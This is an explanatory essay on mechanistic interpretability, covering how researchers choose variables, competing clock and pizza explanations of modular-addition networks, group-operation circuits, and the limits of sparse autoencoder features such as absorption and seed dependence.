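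Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the search for the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without assuming that only one of these levels is real. One neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step in a larger mechanism, and another can explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both explanations are mechanistic, and the lower-level one is no more real than the other. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that the best one for controlling a model's outputs may differ from the best one for detecting deception.

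A more sceptical view is that causal tests can't settle the choice, because they need well-defined variables before they can begin. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made this point about whether obesity causes death. The question has no definite answer until someone says how a person's weight would change and over what period, since diet, surgery and illness have different effects. Similarly, the claim that an attention head makes a model truthful depends on what counts as truthful. Automated searches don't remove the problem, because someone still has to choose the data and the limits on what the search can find. On this view, researchers can at most define their variables, check the definitions by hand against many examples, and publish them so that others can dispute them.

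This seems right about where variables come from and how people name them, but it goes too far if it means that evidence has no bearing on the choice of variables. In the hand-built XOR network, somebody had to propose the 0.5 cut-off, and no formula required it. But ten of the 16 swaps of *a* then contradicted the resulting explanation. An intervention can refute a set of variables together with a claim about how the network uses them, even if it can't show that no better set exists.

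### Contradictions and differences of level

The analogy with biology works for explanations that are all true at once. A description of cells does not conflict with a description of the organ they make up. Two explanations of a network relate this way if merging or leaving out variables turns the finer one into the coarser one. They then agree about every intervention they both cover. Two explanations contradict each other if they predict different outputs for the same intervention.

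Both relations occur in the hand-built network. An explanation that names only the NOR variable and leaves the rest of the computation to a final step is a coarser version of the explanation with NOR and AND. Someone interested only in unit *a* might prefer it. The explanation with NAND and OR has the same level of detail as the one with NOR and AND, but the two imply different results when *a* changes from 2 to 1, so they can't both be right about that change, whatever purpose they serve. Someone who only wants to predict the network's answers could use either, but doesn't need intermediate variables at all.

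The cut-offs conflict less than they seem to. Unit *a* counts how many inputs are 0, so it carries the answer to both NAND (whether at least one input is 0) and NOR (whether both are). The contradiction arises only when an explanation specifies which of these distinctions the output depends on. Finding the same algorithm in two places need not be a contradiction either, since a network can store a variable twice, unless each place is supposed to be the only one that affects the output.

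Applying this test to a large model requires a standard for when two explanations count as the same. For comparisons between models, Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, give conditions under which two models share an interpretation, based on how similar their representations are. Within a single model, the results of Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that circuits can contain different connections but describe the same computation. Their 15 searches on one model could give as many as 15 different answers about which connections the model needs, but might give only one about how it copies a word.

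Even compatible explanations may not be equally informative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us? (2026)* compares circuits made of large components, such as whole MLPs, with circuits made of single neurons. Much the same components appear for each example of a task, but they also appear for unrelated tasks, so the component circuits don't isolate what is particular to a task. The neuron circuits differ between tasks, but they also vary from one example to the next, so they don't describe the task in general. These results are compatible, but neither kind of circuit suits a question about how the model performs one task across many examples.

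## Modular addition described at several grains

Modular addition means dividing *a* + *b* by a fixed number, the modulus, and keeping the remainder. On a clock face, for example, 10 + 3 = 1, because the count starts again after 12. Small networks learn this task almost perfectly, and researchers have described what they learn at several levels of detail. Because the mathematics is simple, we can work out what each description implies.

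### Adding with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add with a modulus of 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. The network soon memorised these, and after about 10,000 passes through them it began to answer the other pairs correctly too. Nanda and colleagues concluded that it had learned the following method:

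1. Turn each input *x* into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(*wx*) and sin(*wx*). The frequency *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, so counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle *k* times.
2. Combine the two points to get cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)), using identities such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
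4. Add up the results for several frequencies and choose the *c* with the highest total.

A clock face shows why the method needs more than one frequency. With *k* = 1, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. With *k* = 5, each hour is 150°. The scores for 10 + 3 are:

| Possible answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | Total |
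|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 12 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 11 or 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 or 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 or 5 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 8 or 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 7 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

With one frequency, the correct answer leads its closest rivals by only 0.13. The second frequency increases the lead to 1.

The trained network relied on five of the 56 available frequencies. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing any one of the five terms from the scores increased the network's error, and removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%. These ablations are good evidence that the network uses these waves, but weaker evidence about step 2, because a network could get from two points on a circle to the wave for their sum in more than one way.

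### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a second way for networks to do modular addition. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. In the standard kind, the attention weights depend on the inputs, which lets the network multiply a quantity from one input by a quantity from the other. In the other kind, the weights are fixed, so the attention layer can only add the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent the inputs. Both kinds solve the task, and both often arrange their embeddings in circles.

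Zhong and colleagues call the original method the clock. It adds the two angles, which requires multiplication, and the result stays on the circle's edge. The pizza method instead finds the midpoint of the two points, which usually lies inside the circle. If *E*ₐ and *E*_b are the points for *a* and *b*, their midpoint is

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

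All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. On a clock face, 12 and 1 add up to 1, and so do 6 and 7. The midpoints of these pairs are at 15° and 195°, measured clockwise from 12, and doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1. A network can approximately double an angle by using absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and two ReLU units are enough to compute an absolute value.

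For one frequency, the two methods give these scores to a possible answer *c*:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 12 and 1, and 0.26 for 10 and 3. For numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7, it is zero, so the method cannot produce an answer. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite. Networks also use several frequencies, and two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

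Multiplying every score by the same positive factor does not change which is highest, so the answers alone can't show which method a network uses. In these experiments, both kinds of network answered every pair correctly. The full list of scores contains more information, but a formula can fit it well without describing the network's method. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle of a pizza network's embeddings, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in the scores, compared with 99% for the pizza formula.

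They used three other measurements to tell the methods apart:

| Measurement | Fixed attention (pizza) | Standard attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity compares how the scores respond to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The pizza method uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the same change to either one has the same effect. Under the clock method, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the value of the other. Distance irrelevance is the variation in the correct answer's score among pairs with the same *a* − *b*, divided by its variation over all pairs. It is low for a pizza network because *a* − *b* largely determines that score. When an intervention keeps only some of the circles, the pizza network fails on the pairs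 that are nearly opposite on those circles.

"Pizza" is a fairly coarse description. Zhong and colleagues proved that the factor cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) appears whenever a network forms a weighted sum of the two points' coordinates that treats *a* and *b* alike. They therefore identify the pizza method by this factor rather than by a particular circuit. The circuit they found was more complicated than the one with two absolute values.

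The boundary between the methods is also blurred. Networks shifted from pizza to clock as their attention was gradually changed from fixed to standard. Some networks may use one method on some circles and the other on the rest. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged their embeddings in circles.

### An approximate remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza are two ways to carry out a single, more abstract algorithm. The algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you split a calculation with a large modulus into calculations with smaller ones. Take 50 + 51 with a modulus of 91, which is 7 × 13. Dividing the inputs by 7 leaves remainders of 1 and 2, so the answer must leave 3. Dividing them by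 13 leaves 11 and 12, which add up to 23, so the answer must leave 23 − 13 = 10. The numbers below 91 that leave 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists, so it is the answer.

Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that differ by multiples of a fixed step. This exact method is impossible when the modulus is prime, as 59 and 113 are, but waves can approximate it. Suppose the modulus is 66 and a wave goes round six times. Its value is exactly 1 at 0, 11, 22, 33, 44 and 55, which form a coset. If the modulus is 67, the same wave is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 11 and 0.98 at 22, and it is still 0.89 at 55. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. Each frequency gives high scores to an approximate coset that contains the correct answer, so the correct answer has the highest total when the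 scores are added.

This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks *m* frequencies at random for a modulus of *n*, then with probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every other by more than δ*m*, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

The highest possible score is *m*. Four frequencies are enough for at least a 50% chance of a lead greater than *m*/10 when *n* = 113, and 12 are enough when *n* is a million. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, both in transformers and in networks without attention. McCracken and colleagues also replaced hidden units with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, and the networks kept their accuracy across a wide range of training settings.

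The coarser description applies to more networks and explains why a few frequencies are enough, which a circuit diagram of one network does not. It also explains why networks with a modulus of 66 tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets. But because it leaves out whether a network multiplies or takes absolute values, it cannot predict which pairs the network will get wrong after a researcher removes some of its circles, whereas the clock and pizza descriptions can. It also does not determine how many hidden units each frequency needs or explain why networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use all the available frequencies instead of a few.

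The comparison with the remainder theorem is also loose. A true remainder rules out every number outside its coset, but a wave is positive for about half of all numbers and only makes some answers more likely than others. The formal definition of an approximate coset has no useful upper limit on size, so even the full set of numbers qualifies. The prediction about the number of frequencies is therefore better evidence for this account than the fact that approximate cosets can describe every network's units.

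### Whether the finer difference is real

Several of the same researchers later argued that clock and pizza networks hardly differ even in their details. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded one network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and examined the inputs to the hidden units for a single frequency. In both networks these inputs formed a disc, as they would if the network had averaged the two points. After training hundreds more networks, they concluded that the pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

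The measurements by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues support a weaker conclusion. They recorded which pair of inputs activates each hidden unit most strongly, and the results were nearly the same for the two kinds of attention, with a statistical distance below 0.04 (0 means identical). But the distance was about 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, the measure that Zhong and colleagues used to rule out the clock. They also found that networks with standard attention have a few units that contain the wave for *a* + *b*, and suggest that the attention layer does a little multiplication. Clock and pizza therefore seem to be extremes of a range. The networks usually called clocks are closer to the pizza end than their name suggests, but they still respond differently from pizza networks to changes in their embeddings.

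Networks can also differ in ways that none of these descriptions capture. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and varied how training distributes the learning signal among the 256 units of the first hidden layer. All the networks that learned the task used the same wave-based algorithm. Standard training concentrated the algorithm in the equivalent of about 154 units. When every unit received a signal of equal size, the algorithm spread over the equivalent of about 254 units, and test accuracy was about two percentage points lower. The spread-out networks held up better when the researchers deleted units at random, while the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast. A description in terms of waves is accurate for both kinds of network but would not help predict these differences.

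### From clock faces to other groups

The clock method also works for multiplication if one relabels each number by its exponent. With a modulus of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, with a modulus of 6. For example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends the clock analysis to multiplication, notes that earlier researchers had found networks using "all frequencies" on this task, with no clear pattern. A single wave in the exponent is a mixture of many frequencies in the original number, so a researcher who uses the original numbers as variables can miss a simple structure.

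Addition on a clock face is an example of a group, a set of actions that one can combine and undo. Another is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects. A network trained on this group receives two reorderings, *x* and *y*, and must identify the single reordering *z* that has the same effect as applying both in sequence.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explained such networks with representation theory, which replaces each action with a matrix so that combining actions becomes multiplying matrices. They proposed that the network multiplies the matrices for *x* and *y*, then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes each candidate *z*. The sum of the final matrix's diagonal entries is largest for the correct *z*. On a clock face, the matrices are rotations and this sum is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the clock method is a special case.

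Dashiell Stander and colleagues explained the same networks using cosets. In their account, a hidden unit might correspond to one coset, such as the 24 reorderings that move the second object to fourth place. The contributions from *x* and *y* cancel when the combined reordering is one of these 24. Otherwise, the unit can be active, and it then lowers the scores of those 24 relative to the rest.

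Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts correctly describe individual units but do not explain how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not worked out how ReLU units multiply the matrices. The coset account gives the condition under which a unit's inputs cancel, but many different weights would meet it, and some would make a network perform badly.

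The missing structure is a set of points that the matrices move among themselves. For five objects, the network can use five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each reordering moves the points just as it moves the objects. A complete circuit has at least one hidden unit for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. A unit's input weight for a reordering *x* depends only on which point *x* moves to a particular place, so the weight is the same for every reordering in a coset. The weight is also a combination of entries from the matrix for *x*, as representation theory predicts.

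This account also explains why networks in the earlier results learned one four-dimensional representation of the group much more often than another with the same number of dimensions. The smallest suitable set has five points for the first representation and ten for the second, so a complete circuit needs 25 units for the first and 100 for the second.

### Proving how accurate a network is

Wu and colleagues tested the rival explanations by how much each could help them prove about a network. One can always find a network's exact accuracy by running it on all 14,400 pairs of reorderings, but that requires no understanding. A good explanation should provide a quicker way to guarantee that the accuracy is at least a certain level. Their procedure is:

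1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the correct answer leads the others in the idealised network. If the explanation is right, the lead is the same for every pair of inputs, so a single run is enough.
3. Use the weights to calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this difference. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

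Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on the group of reorderings. Running a network on every pair took 2.2 seconds on average. A check based on the sets-of-points explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, and when Wu and colleagues inspected these, they found that many did not follow the explanation. Some, for instance, had no units for certain pairs of points. A check based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network.

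Stander and colleagues supported the coset explanation with causal interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network that they knew the explanation did not fit, and the results still favoured it. Passing the interventions was therefore weak evidence for the explanation, although failing them could have refuted it. A strong guarantee is better evidence because it requires the explanation to be both close to the real weights and simple enough to save time. The full list of weights does not meet this requirement because it is perfectly accurate but saves no time.

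Failing to prove anything is much weaker evidence against an explanation. To get a guarantee from cosets alone, Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst case for everything the cosets don't determine, and they acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too strict. Their result still matters for the conjecture by McCracken and colleagues that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on any group. Cosets may well appear in all of these networks, but that would not be enough to explain how the networks compute their answers.

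### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

These disputes all depend on when two networks count as doing the same thing. Sun and Toneva propose a test that does not require researchers to describe the algorithm first. Under their principle, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Congruity is a score for whether two networks share an interpretation. The method first makes variants of each network by altering components that do not affect its behaviour, so each variant should have the same interpretation as its original. It then checks whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, allowing for any linear transformation between them. If the two networks share an interpretation, each outcome should be about equally likely, and congruity is close to 1. If the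 variant is always more similar, congruity is 0.

They first tried this on networks whose algorithms they had written themselves. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. On indirect object identification, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

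Researchers still need some prior analysis to use the test, because they have to know which components they can safely alter, and they still have to choose a grain. Sun and Toneva argue that asking whether two interpretations are equivalent makes sense only relative to a chosen level of abstraction. Some of their sorting algorithms put the list in ascending order and others in descending order. These count as one algorithm if the description is "sort the list, then compare it with the expected one", but as different algorithms if the description includes the order. The same choice arises with clock and pizza networks, which both approximately calculate a remainder but combine their inputs differently.

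## How dictionary size changes the features found in a model

Researchers can work out from the mathematics of modular addition which variables a network might use, but nobody has a comparable list for a language model, which deals with many thousands of concepts. One popular way to produce a list is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. The researcher chooses the dictionary's size, and different sizes give different lists of features.

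### Why single neurons are often poor variables

Neurons seem the obvious variables to start with, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that models store more concepts than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, restate the idea as a formula for a model's activations *x* on an input *t*:

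$$x(t) = \sum_i f_i(t)\, v_i$$

Each *v*ᵢ is a direction that stands for one concept, and *f*ᵢ(*t*) is how strongly that concept is present. There are many more directions than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, but they come close. This works because most concepts are absent from any given input.

Suppose a layer with only two units has to represent three concepts, A, B and C. It can space their directions 120° apart:

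| Concept present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 responds to all three concepts and unit 2 responds to two, so neither unit is a good variable. We can still get a reading for each concept by measuring how far the activations extend along its direction and setting negative values to zero. If only A is present, the measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is half the correct value for A and B. Directions in a large model overlap much less than these three, but the readings still become less accurate as more concepts appear together.

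### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. Its encoder calculates how active each feature is, and its decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here *m* is the dictionary size, each *v*ᵢ is a direction of length one, *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the activation of that feature (never negative, and usually zero), and *b* is a fixed vector. The last term, ε(*x*), is the error, which is whatever the sum fails to reproduce. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

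$$\lVert \varepsilon(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

*S* is the sparsity penalty, which in many designs is the sum of all the feature activations. A larger λ leads to fewer active features and a larger error. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* most active features for each input. This objective does not depend on what the model's later layers do with the activations. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders as correlational, in a field that mostly relies on causal tests.

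The effect of dictionary size is easiest to see in a series of eight sparse autoencoders that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Four of the eight gave these results:

| Dictionary size | Average number of active features | Squared error | Prediction quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|
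| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The last column measures how well GPT-2 predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. On this scale, 100% is the model's normal performance, and 0% is its performance when zeros replace the activations.

The reconstruction error shrinks as the dictionary grows but does not vanish, and the model may depend on it. Marks and colleagues looked for circuits of features that two language models use to match verbs to subjects, and included the errors as extra components. When they removed the errors in the residual stream, the circuits performed much worse. An explanation based only on the features therefore leaves out something the model uses.

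### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, a single feature often splits into several. Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, that split into three in a larger dictionary. One responded to the letters, one to the digits and one to encoded text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L" in a dictionary for Google's Gemma-2-2B. They don't consider this kind of splitting a problem, because both features are easy to identify and some questions need the finer distinction.

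Absorption is more serious. It leaves gaps in a general feature wherever a more specific feature activates in its place. In another Gemma dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that activates on most words that start with S. It does not activate on "short", although the model can spell "short" and a simple probe correctly classifies its first letter. A second feature, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe's "starts with S" direction as the general feature's is, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of first-letter information.

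To check that the "starts with S" information in the "short" feature matters, they switched the feature off and measured how much the model still favoured S as the first letter. This had a much larger effect than switching off any other feature. When they first removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction, switching the feature off made no significant difference.

The sparsity penalty explains why a dictionary would develop such gaps. Suppose "short" and "starts with S" are represented by perpendicular directions of length one. Both concepts are present whenever the word "short" appears. Two separate features would each have an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can reproduce their sum with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Training therefore favours a merged feature for "short" and a general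 "starts with S" feature that is inactive whenever the merged one is active.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four invented concepts and a dictionary of four features. When the concepts occurred independently, the dictionary recovered them perfectly. When the second concept could occur only alongside the first, one feature responded to the first concept only when the second was absent, and another feature combined the two. They also found absorption in every language model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Their results suggest that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity is not enough to prevent it.

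Splitting affects only how detailed an explanation is, but absorption can make an explanation false. Someone who labels the general feature "starts with S" would expect that switching it off stops the model from identifying the first letter of "short", but that would be wrong. A feature that seemed to detect deception could similarly fail to activate on some deceptive text, which would be hard to notice by looking only at the cases where it activates.

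### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a model's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that the features do not divide into smaller ones. They tested completeness by "stitching" dictionaries together. They started with a 768-feature dictionary for GPT-2 small, added features one at a time from a 1,536-feature dictionary, and recorded how the reconstruction error changed.

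The effect of adding a feature depended on whether the smaller dictionary already had a similar one. Adding a feature usually reduced the error if its cosine similarity to every existing feature was below 0.7, because it supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked. Adding a feature with a closer match usually increased the error, because the combined dictionary then counted the same information twice. Of the 1,536 features, 657 were below the threshold, and adding all of them reduced the error by almost 10%.

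One of the new features responds to the phrase "make sure". The nearest features in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this feature is active, error is higher than elsewhere by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and by 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller dictionary therefore misses something, and its error doesn't come only from describing the same things more coarsely.

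Leask and colleagues then replaced the remaining features with their counterparts from the larger dictionary. When several features resembled each other across the two dictionaries, the researchers swapped them as a group. They repeated the two steps to convert the smallest dictionary into larger ones, up to 12,288 features. The swaps almost always reduced the number of active features. The method also worked on two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, although the threshold separating new features from familiar ones was 0.4.

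Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in the smaller ones, which is the opposite of splitting. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Describing a blue square takes two active features in a dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, but only one in a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the combinations, even if the model stores colour and shape separately.

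To look for features that combine simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary instead of on the model's activations. This second autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A rugby feature broke down into several features, including those for sports, Ireland and words that start with R.

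Given descriptions of these smaller features, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The smaller features also resembled those in ordinary dictionaries of a similar size, so many features in a large dictionary seem to be combinations of features from a small one.

These results are strong evidence against treating the features of a large dictionary as atomic. They are weaker evidence about what the features are made of, because the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. They also don't show which description fits the model's computation. Later layers might respond to "Einstein" as a whole or to "scientist" and "German" separately, and researchers would need to intervene on the model to find out. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

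### Different features from the same data

A canonical set would also have to be unique. One way to test this is to train two dictionaries of the same size on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets their initial weights. Leask and colleagues found good agreement for GPT-2 small, where 94% of the features in one dictionary had a counterpart in the other with a similarity above 0.7.

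Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement in larger dictionaries that keep only the *k* most active features. They paired each feature with a unique partner and counted the pair as shared only if both the encoder and decoder weights matched. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for one layer of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even across nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

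Their stricter matching doesn't explain the gap between 94% and 42%, because looking for each feature's nearest neighbour gave almost the same result. The design of the autoencoder matters more. Dictionaries trained with a penalty on total activation, like those of Leask and colleagues, agreed more than those that keep only the *k* largest activations. Longer training also increased agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

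Larger dictionaries overlap less from one training run to the next. They should overlap more if each run found a different sample from a single true list of features, one far too long for any dictionary to hold. This isn't decisive evidence against such a list, because features that rarely activate are the least likely to have a counterpart in another run, and a larger dictionary may contain more of them. Many of the unshared features are also easy to interpret, which fits the idea of a single list. For instance, one responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

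Dictionaries may also disagree less about subspaces than about individual features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that the subspaces occupied by features recur across seeds even where the individual features do not. Two dictionaries might therefore divide the same plane along different directions, and the plane would then be a better choice of variable than any one feature.

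### Searching for known variables

Another test is to specify a variable in advance and see how well different methods can find it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) did this with interchange interventions in *MIB*, their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One task uses multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", and the variable is the position of the correct answer among the four options. If the correct answer is fourth in the base prompt and second in the source prompt, replacing the base's value of this variable with the source's should make the model choose the second option in the base.

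They used distributed alignment search to learn directions specifically for each variable. For ordinary activation dimensions and for sparse autoencoder features, they trained a mask that selects which ones to swap. As a baseline, they swapped the layer's whole list of activations at one word. The interchange intervention accuracies below are averages across layers:

| Variable and model | Whole list | Ordinary dimensions | Sparse autoencoder features | Distributed alignment search |
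|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, simple questions (Gemma-2 2B) | 43% | 56% | 48% | 79% |
| Answer position, science questions (Gemma-2 2B) | 43% | 63% | 54% | 76% |
| Continent of a city (Gemma-2 2B) | 48% | 63% | 64% | 75% |
| Carried one in addition (Llama-3.1 8B) | 35% | 52% | 41% | 52% |

Sparse autoencoder features did no better overall than ordinary dimensions, and often did worse. Distributed alignment search usually did best, but its lead is hard to interpret because its training directly maximises the score. The layer 8 MLP and the planted pathways also show that it can succeed through directions the model does not normally use.

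The comparison between features and ordinary dimensions is fairer, because both existed before anyone specified the variable and the same kind of training selected from each. Ordinary dimensions can do well even if single neurons are poor variables, because a mask can select many dimensions at once, and a group can isolate a variable that no single member can. Absorption may partly explain why features do badly, since a mask would have to include every specific feature that has taken over part of a general one.

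Mueller and colleagues used one publicly available family of dictionaries for each model, so a better dictionary could change the result. They also set up a public leaderboard for new methods, and the figures here are only its 2025 baselines. The test favours variables that researchers already have in mind, whereas sparse autoencoders are attractive mainly because they can suggest new ones.

### Variables that a list of directions misses

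A dictionary describes activations as a sum of separate features, but some variables may need several dimensions at once. Engels and colleagues call such variables irreducible. By their definition, a two-dimensional feature is reducible if one can rotate it into two parts that either vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or never occur together, like separate features for different breeds of dog.

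A circle is irreducible because its horizontal and vertical coordinates depend on each other and are usually both nonzero. A sparse autoencoder tends to represent a circle with many features that point to different places on it. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped features with similar directions and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, they found days of the week, months and years arranged in order around circles, but few other groups of this kind that they could interpret.

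They then tested whether larger models use the circles to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They moved the activations to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole layer's activations. GPT-2 also has a circle but answered only eight questions correctly, so finding a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

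It is also unclear whether the circle represents a continuous variable. Engels and colleagues observed that "very early on Monday" shifts the activations towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts them towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts of at most 6.3° in Llama-3.1-8B, where neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of a similar size.

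Gupta and colleagues then changed the model's activations on sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activations halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the circle's plane shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. When they moved the activations steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's output stayed nearly constant near each day and changed quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

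If this is right, a dictionary with one feature for each day might be closer to the model's own variables than a continuous angle, although it would not record which days are neighbours. This view also fits the earlier intervention, which showed that the plane carries the identity of the day but did not show that the model adds days by rotating around a circle. Gupta and colleagues also cite work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, who found that a model can arrange cyclic concepts in a circle without using the circle to calculate. However, days are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour may behave differently.

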